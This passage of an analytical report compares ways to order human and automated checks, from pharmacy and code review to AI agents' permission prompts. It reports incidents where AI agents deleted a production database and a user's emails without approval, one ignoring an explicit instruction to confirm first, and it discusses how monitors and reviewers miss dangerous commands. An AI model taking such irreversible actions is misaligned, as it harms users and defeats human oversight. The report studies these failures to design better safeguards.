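Ojha's team envisions sending unflagged orders straight to dispensing and flagged ones to a pharmacist. That would remove 56% of the pharmacists' reviews of these medicines, but it would also let through 39% of the orders that failed pharmacist review. Problems would be only slightly more common among the orders pharmacists still reviewed, because a flag raised the odds of a problem by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 4.3 for the airport explosives detector. Pharmacists would still approve about 97% of those orders.

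The 39% is probably less serious than it sounds. The researchers examined the 105 rejected orders that the software had passed and found no significant safety concerns. Many involved a change of schedule, and in 19 cases the software and the pharmacist had both spotted a duplicate but kept different copies. An escalation can therefore miss many of the things a reviewer would change without missing much that is dangerous. But the researchers treated the pharmacists' decisions as correct, so they couldn't count errors that the pharmacists missed, and half of the pharmacists' reviews took ten seconds or less.

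### AI that decides what pharmacists read

Newer systems use AI to find the orders that need a pharmacist's review. In Singapore, the hospital group NUHS (2026) has built a tool called MedVerify, which looks for inappropriate doses, dangerous combinations and other reasons not to give a medicine. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 orders a day, which takes about 310 hours a week, or roughly 24 seconds per order. NUHS plans to introduce the tool gradually from the end of 2027.

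The tool was about 95% accurate in early testing, but that figure is weak evidence of safety. If 2% of orders need changing, as at the Mayo Clinic, software that approved every order would be 98% accurate. Before treating such a tool's approval as final, a hospital would need to know what share of dangerous orders the tool catches, which NUHS has not published.

*Using machine learning to predict pharmaceutical interventions during medication prescription review* (2025) also covers predicting which prescriptions need a pharmacist. An earlier model, described in NYU's *Researchers find novel means of flagging inpatient pharmacy orders for intervention*, used only the prescriber's behaviour and the context of the order. A pharmacist who receives such a flag still has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the prescription. The two checks therefore use different evidence, which could make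 them less likely to miss the same errors.

Hospitals can also select orders for review by how much harm a mistake would do. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes work by Jourdan and colleagues, who used software to pick out high-risk and restricted medicines for pharmacists to review. By their own estimate, this prevented 73 days of intensive care over six months, along with other hospital stays, and saved about five euros for every euro spent. An advantage of this method is that pharmacists can't read the selection as a verdict on whether the order is safe.

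AI can also reduce the number of warnings by learning which ones each prescriber tends to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this among remedies so far shown only to be feasible at single sites. But if tired doctors have been dismissing an important warning, the software could learn to stop showing it.

### How rarely the second nurse checks independently

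Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines at the bedside. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right drug and dose separately. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the calculated dose.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed check and only 36 (1.0%) an independent one. The hospital's records would have shown almost perfect compliance. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* also warns that a completed form doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently.

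Required double checks had no clear effect on errors, with a plausible range from 35% lower odds to 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because they do this when something worries them and then look more carefully. However, 29% falls within the range for required checks, so the two results may not differ. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

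Westbrook and colleagues had only 36 independent checks, too few to tell whether independence helps. A randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two other children's hospitals suggests that it does, but less than expected. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of planted errors, and pairs checking independently caught 78%. The pairs would have caught about 89% if each member had performed as well as a nurse working alone and the two had missed errors independently.

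Some of the shortfall seems to come from nurses who relaxed because a colleague would check after them. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two. Adding the second check had no measurable benefit for these nurses, while more experienced nurses caught 83% of errors in pairs and 63% alone. Cymek's laboratory inspectors did no worse when they went first than when they checked alone, so whether first checkers relax may depend on the task or on experience.

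## Code review after automated checks

Software teams also check work in stages, and their public records let researchers follow what reviewers wrote over many years. On GitHub, the largest site for open-source code, a developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the proposed edits line by line. The change then usually goes through several checks:

1. A server builds the program with the change included and runs the project's tests. Developers call this continuous integration, or CI.
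2. Static analysis tools read the code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a value that nothing uses.
3. On many projects, an AI reviewer now comments on the change.
4. A colleague reads the code, may ask for corrections, and decides whether to approve it. Someone then merges the approved change into the main version.

Continuous integration (CI) filters changes before human review when reviewers wait for it to pass. One developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said, "we do not even start reviews before CI is green". An AI reviewer usually only gives advice, so a person can approve the change whatever the AI wrote.

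### Less discussion after automated testing

Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that adopted Travis-CI, the most popular continuous integration service on the site at the time. After adoption, developers discussed pull requests less but didn't revise them any less, so they seemed to be doing the same amount of work with less discussion.

There are two obvious explanations for the lower number of comments. Automated checks may have replaced trivial comments, such as those pointing out that a change breaks the build, and left reviewers to think about harder problems. Or reviewers may have relaxed because the tests had passed. We can't tell which happened from the number of comments alone.

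The steady number of revisions fits the first explanation better, because developers would have had less reason to revise their changes if nobody had noticed problems any more. Some developers also give that explanation. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, developers said in 58% of 578 statements about code review that continuous integration affected it, and in 15% that it did not. But only 25 statements mentioned that reviewers could focus better on matters such as logic, security and design, while 139 simply mentioned automation.

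*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to the second explanation. It studied 1,194 projects that adopted a code review bot, a program that posts automatic comments on pull requests. Nearly all of these bots reported how much of the code the project's tests covered. After adopting a bot, projects merged more pull requests and rejected fewer, and the merged ones received fewer comments. Developers told the researchers that the bot's comments made maintainers, the people who run a project, more confident about merging. That confidence could be justified, since a change with good tests is safer, but high test coverage doesn't show that the code does the right thing.

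The decline in comments was also very small. In Wessel and colleagues' statistical model, comments on merged pull requests rose by about 2% when the bot arrived, then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. The decline would take roughly a year to cancel the initial rise. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) adds that the researchers couldn't see email or private messages, so some of the discussion may have moved there.

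Other projects show different patterns. *GitHub Actions* found that after projects adopted GitHub's own automation service, accepted changes received more discussion and rejected ones less. In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, Rahman and Roy (2018) examined 578,000 automated builds and found that new people were more likely to join a review after a successful build. A successful build can therefore attract reviewers as well as reassure them, although some of these people may have been waiting for the build to finish.

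The first explanation has somewhat more support, but none of these studies counted the bugs that reviewers missed. A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read every line, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns that review activity differs from review effectiveness.

### Starting from someone else's comments

Experiments with planted bugs can measure what reviewers miss. In 2020, Spadini and colleagues asked 85 people, 57 of them practitioners and the rest students, to review a piece of code. Some could see an existing comment that pointed out a bug. The researchers expected these reviewers to search for similar bugs and overlook other kinds. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the comment reminded them of a type of bug developers don't usually look for, but did not make them overlook other kinds.

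A full review written by an AI seems to affect people differently. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs in which the researchers had planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to errors in logic. Developers started with no review, a review by ChatGPT, or a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last review but told developers that it came from a machine. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

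| Starting point | Problems reported, on average | Planted problems found in a typical review | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| A review listing every planted problem | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems but did not find more of the planted ones. The extra problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated each problem's seriousness from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, while the additional ones that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. One of the bugs ChatGPT missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

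ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews contained 50%. The developers therefore found only about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed, a rough figure because it combines an average with a median. People without help found half of the planted problems. If the developers had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71%. As with the commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, these problems may have been harder for people to see.

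Tufano and colleagues also recorded where the developers commented. Those who worked without help commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both conditions, but people without help looked in different places from one another, while people with the same AI review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned. A team that relies on two reviewers therefore gains less from the second if both start from the same list.

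The developers didn't save time either. The differences in time could be due to chance, and even with a perfect review, developers showed no sign of working faster, since they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They were about equally confident in all three conditions.

Developers who had ChatGPT's review found as many planted problems as those without it, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates the result when it says the experiment shows that starting from an AI review is counterproductive. The experiment was also small, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from halving the odds of finding a given problem to doubling them. The AI reviewer was GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. A better one would leave fewer problems for people to find, though people might then trust it more.

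The two experiments may have had different results because a full review suggests that someone has searched all of the code, which gives readers more reason than a single comment does to think that the unmarked lines are fine. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differed in many other ways.

### An untested recommendation

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after a person has finished their own. They didn't test that order, and no published experiment on code review appears to have compared it with showing the AI's review first. The closest evidence comes from experiments in other fields, such as the X-ray experiments and *First Impressions*. In *First Impressions*, showing the AI summary first also gave it more influence on shoppers' intention to buy.

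Some radiologists were reluctant to revise their first answer. This would matter less in code review, because the developer can receive the AI's comments alongside the person's. In the experiment with planted problems, a person and ChatGPT reviewing separately would together have found about 71% of the problems, assuming that they missed problems independently.

That estimate assumes that people review just as carefully when they know an AI will check the code after them. It also leaves out the time people spend finding problems that a machine could have found first. If a developer waits a day for a colleague's comments and then learns that the code doesn't compile, both have lost time. Running the build and tests before the colleague's review avoids this, and an AI's comments can still stay hidden until the colleague has finished.

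### Files shown last

The order of items within a review also affects what people find. GitHub and similar tools show changed files in alphabetical order, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, after allowing for their length and whether they contained tests.

They then gave 106 people a change spread over five files of similar length, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They renamed the files for about half of the participants so that the two bugs switched positions.

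| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one level of membership | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing command that let a shipping calculation run on into the next case | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Participants also had the first file on their screens longer than the last, 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Afterwards, about three quarters of them said the position of each bug had made no difference to whether they found it. Like the shoppers who misjudged what had influenced them, they were poor judges of what affected their attention.

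Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools could show the most problematic files first. Reviewers would then be freshest when they read the files most likely to contain mistakes, and the software wouldn't have to comment on any line. They might still assume that the software had rated the files at the bottom of the list as safe.

### Review at a company where AI writes most of the code

The largest change in recent years is the amount of code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of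 reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Even among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. That pattern fits people who had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without it, although the falling share alone looks like the relaxed reviewing that people feared when projects adopted automated tests. The workload and the AI reviews increased together, so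 He and colleagues can't separate their effects.

When people did review AI-written code, they reviewed it no less closely than other code. After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

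The reduced review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix shortly after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, such as code that works today and will be hard to maintain. Counting reversals also misses bugs that a company repairs without reversing the change that caused them.

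Late in the study, the company began letting some pull requests through with only an AI's approval. This is escalation if the AI sends the rest to a person, and it changes the question from how carefully people review changes to which changes they see. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read.

### More comments, and little faster

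An AI reviewer can also increase the work that reaches people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025, with others who had not yet started. Maintainers who used it had about 14% more review comments per pull request and reviewed about 10% more pull requests. This may be partly because quick feedback encouraged people to submit more changes, at least in the first month.

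Pull requests that people submitted and Copilot reviewed were merged slightly faster. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to be merged than a pull request without a Copilot review. Pull requests that bots submitted and Copilot reviewed were about 21% less likely to be merged. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI review makes handling human submissions more efficient and slows down those from bots. But they compared both groups with all pull requests that Copilot hadn't reviewed, from people and bots alike, so bots' submissions might merge more slowly with or without Copilot. The study also didn't measure defects, so the faster merges could reflect either useful help or less careful reading.

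Other recent work also indicates that AI review doesn't solve the problem of volume. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI reviewers reduced manual effort in some cases but also added comments without shortening the wait for a decision. Most developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but the survey didn't support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that people often turn to AI because they are already overloaded, which could hide some of its benefit.

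*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of changed code in open-source projects for AI research. Another person had reviewed fewer than 30% of the merged changes from contributors who submitted in very large volumes. The falling comment rate suggests that people pay less attention to each line, but longer changes would also lower the rate. At the company with the doubling goal, AI-written pull requests changed about 56% more lines than others.

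### Why OpenAI accepted more missed bugs

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI decided how confident the AI reviewer in Codex must be before it comments. OpenAI prioritized precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct, over recall, the share of bugs it catches. It accepted a modest increase in missed bugs because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

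Their reasoning can be written as a formula. Let $p$ be the chance that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if it is, $V$ the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ the extra damage from a false alarm, such as lost trust. A comment is worth making if

$$pS-V-(1-p)F>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. If fixing a small bug now saves 20 minutes later, the AI should comment only when it is at least 50% sure it is right. If the comment could prevent the loss of a database that would take 200 hours to rebuild, the AI should comment even when the chance that it is right is only about 1 in 800. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs would therefore comment far too rarely on irreversible actions.

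The formula treats each comment separately, but alert fatigue makes each false alarm more damaging as their number grows. Trębacz and colleagues use deliberately oversensitive automated checks in training, which avoids this problem because no developer has to read the alarms. Claude Code's auto mode also keeps most alarms from reaching people by sending blocked requests back to the agent.

In use, the Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Developers changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests, though a comment that led to no change wasn't necessarily wrong. Prescribers usually follow drug warnings far less often, which suggests that people pay more attention to automated warnings that are selective.

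High precision also makes a lack of comments less informative. The reviewer left no comment on the other 64% of Codex's pull requests, and in some of them it may have detected a possible bug but not reported it because its confidence was too low. A colleague who sees no comments may wrongly conclude that the tool has found the code safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They also report that fewer merged changes needed later bug fixes, but give no figures.

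Another problem is that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. In a test on bugs that developers had already confirmed, the AI reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. This could mean that a model tends to overlook its own kind of mistake, although the two sets of bugs may also have differed in difficulty. If models do overlook such mistakes, a human reviewer adds most by checking code where the AI found nothing, but the experiment with ChatGPT's reviews suggests that people tend not to look there.

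### From pull requests to live commands

A team that merges a bad change can usually restore the earlier version from the project's history, so a missed bug does only the damage that occurs before somebody notices it. A team can therefore reasonably let some changes through without human review and track how many it has to reverse. An agent's command to delete live data can't be reversed this way, so a stable revert rate at a software company doesn't show that such commands are safe to run without review. Some pull requests carry the same risk, such as one that removes a column from a customer database as soon as the team deploys it.

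Code reviewers also know from a passing automated test that the changed program worked when the server ran it on a separate machine. An automated check on a command can't provide that evidence. A classifier that approves a deletion, for example, has only read the request and its context, much as a static analysis tool or an AI reviewer reads code. The evidence that automated testing freed reviewers from trivial work therefore doesn't show that a classifier's approval would do the same for someone answering permission prompts.

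Code review also takes longer than answering a permission prompt, which may take half a minute or less. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review spent almost an hour on programs of at most 528 lines and still stayed close to the lines it had marked, so automated marks can steer people even when they aren't in a hurry.

A reviewer is unlikely to overlook part of a short command, since it fits on one line. The code review findings apply more directly when an agent asks to run a long script or a chain of commands, where a deletion at the end might get less attention than one at the start. Splitting the chain would put the deletion in its own prompt, but the reviewer would have more prompts to answer.

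## Ordering the checks before an agent deletes a production database

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. That one request erased the production database and the backups attached to the volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

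The agent didn't ask anyone. If it had, the person would have seen a short request to delete a volume, with no obvious sign that the volume held live data. The outcome would have depended on how the checks were arranged.

### Putting the gate outside the agent

No order of checks helps if the agent can skip them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "Confirm before acting", but it deleted the contents of her inbox (Fortune, 2026). The agent removed hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using (IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

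Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links the failure to context compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses the earlier part, and instructions can be lost. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction.

Yue's instruction was only a sentence in the agent's input, so nothing enforced it. A real gate would have been a separate program between the agent and the mail service that held every deletion until it was approved. If the agent had then lost the instruction, its deletion requests would have waited in a queue. The agent must also have no way around the gate. For example, a gate that checks only shell commands can't stop a deletion if the agent has a key to call the cloud provider directly.

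The stop button also needs to be separate from the agent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes advice from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, that safeguards for OpenClaw, such as kill switches, should run on a system the agent can't tamper with.

### One request through four pipelines

Suppose an agent sends the PocketOS request to a gate that it can't bypass.

When a machine filter checks the request before a person does, a block from the filter means the agent gets a refusal and the database survives. If the filter passes the request, the person sees it among thousands of other requests that passed, and knows, or can work out, that the filter flagged no problem. The person can refuse a request the filter passed but can't release one it blocked. There is no later check, so if the person approves the request, PocketOS loses its database.

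Under escalation, a person reviews only the requests that the machine flags. If the machine passes the deletion request, the deletion runs and nobody notices until customers complain. If the machine flags it, the person sees the request with an alarm attached, knows that many alarms are false, and can overrule this one. The database is lost if the machine wrongly passes the request or the person wrongly overrules the alarm.

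**Human review, then an automated check.** The person reviews each request without seeing a machine's verdict, but knows that a machine will check whatever they approve and can still block the deletion. The database is lost only if both miss the danger, but the person has to read everything the agent asks to do.

In a **mixed design**, a fixed rule sends every irreversible action to a person, regardless of the automated check's result. The person sees a small number of requests and knows only that each would be permanent. They decide before seeing the automated result, and either the person or the automated check can block the deletion. The automated check alone decides on all other actions. As with hard stops on prescriptions, someone has to be able to release an urgent action that the automated check has wrongly blocked. That should be a second person, because the first has already approved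 the action.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 requests were dangerous, and the machine caught 90% of those. To compare the mixed design with the others, suppose that 200 of the requests are irreversible and that 20 of those are dangerous. Suppose also that the person catches half of the dangerous requests they see in every design, and that nobody releases a blocked action.

| Pipeline | Requests the person reviews | Irreversible dangerous actions that run | Other dangerous actions that run |
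|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 9,811 | 1 | 4 |
| Escalation | 189 | 11 | 44 |
| Backstop | 10,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Mixed | 200 | 1 | 8 |

The mixed design protects against irreversible harm as well as a filter or backstop does, and it needs about a fiftieth of the reviews. It lets through four more dangerous actions, but a team can undo those. A reviewer could also spend longer on each request. Hossain and colleagues measured a median time of 33 seconds for their most informative prompt. At that rate, 200 reviews take less than two hours and 9,811 take about 90 hours.

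These figures depend on the guess that only 2% of requests are irreversible. If half were, the mixed design would tire reviewers nearly as much as a backstop.

### How much the reviewer's care matters

In a filter or a backstop, the machine misses 10 of the 100 dangerous requests. Let $h$ be the share of those ten that the person catches. The number that run is then

$$10(1-h)$$

whichever check comes first. Order can change the result only by changing $h$. A person who catches half of the machine's misses leaves 5 dangerous requests. If $h$ is 0.05, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the commands that its classifier had missed, 9.5 run.

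The order of the checks can therefore let through at most $10h$ more dangerous requests, because that is all the person was catching. This limit is half a request in 10,000 for reviewers like Anthropic's testers, and could be several for good reviewers. Three experiments from other fields give an idea of the size of the effect, because each measured how many of a machine's misses people found with and without the machine's help.

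| Task | $h$ without the machine | $h$ with the machine | Dangerous requests that would run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 85% | 66% | 1.5, rising to 3.4 |
| Mammograms | 71% | 39% | 2.9, rising to 6.1 |
| Prescriptions | 51% | 22% | 4.9, rising to 7.8 |

If people reviewing agents' requests behaved the same way, those who saw the machine's verdict would approve two or three more dangerous requests in every 10,000. Adding a later check might not stop all of these, because the people who worked without a machine had no later check to rely on and may have been more careful as a result. The drops in the mammogram and prescribing experiments may also have other causes.

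A careless change to the machine can do more damage than the wrong order. The machine in the example wrongly blocks 99 harmless requests, and a team might be tempted to loosen it on the grounds that a person will check afterwards. If loosening it lowers its catch rate from 90% to 80%, the number of dangerous requests that run becomes

$$20(1-h).$$

The stricter machine with no human reviewer lets 10 through. The looser machine with a reviewer is worse than that whenever $h$ is below 0.5, and at $h=0.05$ it lets 19 through. In general, if a team lowers the machine's catch rate from $m$ to $m'$, the reviewer makes up for it only if

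$$h\ge\frac{m-m'}{1-m'}.$$

Lowering the rate from 90% to 85% would require a reviewer who catches at least a third of the machine's misses.

This estimate may be slightly too pessimistic, because the stricter machine could catch the extra misses, and people may find them easier to catch too. Anthropic's testers caught about 15% of the commands that its classifier blocked. If reviewers caught 15% of the ten extra misses and 5% of the original ten, 18 dangerous requests would run instead of 19, which is still far more than with the stricter machine.

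### Whether the human check is worth keeping

At $h=0.05$, a person checking requests after a filter would have to read for 27 hours, at ten seconds a request, to prevent half a dangerous action on average. The human check could reasonably be dropped, and Anthropic has largely done so for routine work. Its classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it isn't affected by fatigue. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

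Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people supervise agents badly partly because of how companies design them, a problem they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge the agent's actions while doing their own work, and the agent produces more text than they can read. As they hand over more of the work, they lose practice in the skills they need to notice a mistake.

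They also describe how this could get worse if developers use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired reviewer approves requests that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would produce agents whose requests are even easier to approve without careful review.

The long-term part of this argument has less evidence than the short-term part. Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports and on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. They cite no study that tracks whether people get worse at reviewing agents' actions after months of approving them. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequence, which is direct evidence that design affects how well people review.

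Machines now outperform tired reviewers on routine commands, but a company can use both checks to protect a production database, so what matters is whether the person catches anything the machine misses. Most of the real overreach that Anthropic's classifier let through involved a mistake about what the user had agreed to. The owner of the PocketOS database would have known at once that they hadn't agreed to lose it, if the prompt had told them what was on the volume. The owner's $h$ could be much higher than that of paid testers working on somebody else's code, though nobody has measured it.

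For 200 irreversible requests, $h$ doesn't have to be very high for human review to be worthwhile. At $h=0.5$, the person prevents one permanent loss for less than two hours' work. At $h=0.05$, they prevent a tenth of a loss on average, which would still be worthwhile if avoiding a typical loss were worth more than 20 hours' work; for comparison, PocketOS was down for 30 hours.

### What evidence supports each part of the mixed design

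Nobody appears to have tested the whole mixed design. Experiments support some of its parts, and the rest are inferences from how the failures happen.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Sending irreversible actions to a person | Inferred |
| Recording the person's decision before showing the verdict | Tested on X-rays, inferred for agents |
| Showing evidence and effects instead of a verdict | Tested on fact-checking and on agents' requests |
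| Checking that the command run is the one approved | Inferred |
| Delay, backup or staged deletion | Inferred, with one real recovery |
| Planted test requests | Tested on visual search, inferred for agents |

#### Routing by reversibility

People can disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic version called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers would probably disagree about the same sorts of action, such as installing a new software package. But whether a company has another copy of its database is a question of fact, so a rule can use the answer.

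The text of the command doesn't contain that answer, though. Turan's set includes `rm -rf node_modules`, which looks alarming but deletes files that a developer can download again, and `git reset --hard`, which can destroy work that exists nowhere else. Deleting the PocketOS volume would have been far less serious if the company had kept recent backups elsewhere. A routing rule should therefore depend on what the action affects. A team could label every volume that holds live data and treat any unlabelled volume as irreversible.

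The rule also has to apply at the cloud provider, where the deletion takes place. Some of the commands that people missed most often in the browser game ran a script whose contents weren't in the command. A rule that checks only the command's text would also miss a deletion inside such a script, but the cloud provider receives the same deletion request however the agent produced it.

If every request to delete a production database goes to a human reviewer, the reviewer can't infer from receiving one whether an automated check flagged it. The same is true for pharmacists reviewing high-risk medicines that hospitals always send to them. No experiment has compared reviewers who receive requests because the action is irreversible with reviewers who receive them because an automated check flagged them.

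#### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "pre-commitment", in which people record their own view before they see the automated result. The X-ray experiments give this modest support. Answering first made veterinary radiologists slightly less likely to follow the AI and made almost no difference to breast radiologists. Either check can block a deletion, so the reviewer never needs to change their mind, and the software can keep the automated verdict hidden from them.

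Hiding the machine's result takes no extra time, because the machine can check the request while the person reads. But the person must also see the requests that the machine would block, which keeps the dangerous share of the 200 irreversible requests at 10%. If the machine first removed the 18 dangerous requests it could recognise, along with about 2 harmless ones, only 2 of the remaining 180 would be dangerous, or about 1%. People usually miss fewer targets when targets are common, and reviewing about 20 more requests is a small amount of extra work to keep dangerous ones from becoming rare. The letter-search experiments suggest a limit, because seeing one kind of target more often didn't help people find another kind.

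A reviewer can still approve by habit and leave the checking to the machine. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers a question at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption their approval rests on. A reviewer who had to answer "this volume holds only test data" would at least have a reason to check.

#### Evidence instead of a verdict

The most detailed test of what to show people is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people checked whether sentences written by an AI were true. An AI fact-checker was more accurate overall than the average person, at 87.7% compared with 75.1%. People did better on the 280 sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident, so the researchers gave those sentences to people, which is a form of escalation.

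Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then got help on these difficult sentences from different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

People who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

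The cases where the AI was wrong are the closest match to dangerous requests that a machine has passed. Evidence alone did no harm in those cases, but it didn't clearly help either. This suggests that showing evidence keeps the machine's mistakes from lowering $h$ but doesn't raise $h$ much. Hossain and colleagues did raise the catch rate with their prompts, but they didn't choose requests that a classifier had missed.

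In a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking, quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people without help. Someone who has supervised the same database for years may likewise gain little from extra evidence, and seeing the AI's verdict could still make their review less accurate.

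*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a compromise in which people saw a model's two most likely answers, on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People who saw the model's output still adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so offering a choice doesn't eliminate overreliance on the model.

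For the PocketOS request, an evidence-based prompt might show the reviewer that the volume holds the production database, that customers are using it now, that its only backups are on the same volume, and that deletion is permanent. The software should get these facts from the cloud provider, not the agent, because an agent that has mistaken a live volume for a test one would describe it to the reviewer as a test volume.

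#### Checking that the approved command is the one that runs

An agent could get approval for one action and then run another because of a fault or an attack. The meaning of the approved text might also change if a script is edited after the person has read it, or if a name such as "old-backup" starts to point to a different volume.

A program can prevent this without judging whether the deletion is wise. When the person approves, it computes a digital fingerprint of the exact request, covering the account, the volume's permanent identifier and the contents of any script. It does so again just before the deletion, and stops if the two fingerprints differ. The approval should also expire after a few minutes, because a volume that was empty when the person approved may no longer be empty.

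Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks of this type for properties that don't require judgement. Such a check gives the reviewer less reason to relax than a classifier does, because it obviously can't correct a bad decision. This is a guess, but the check is useful even if the guess is wrong.

#### Making the deletion reversible

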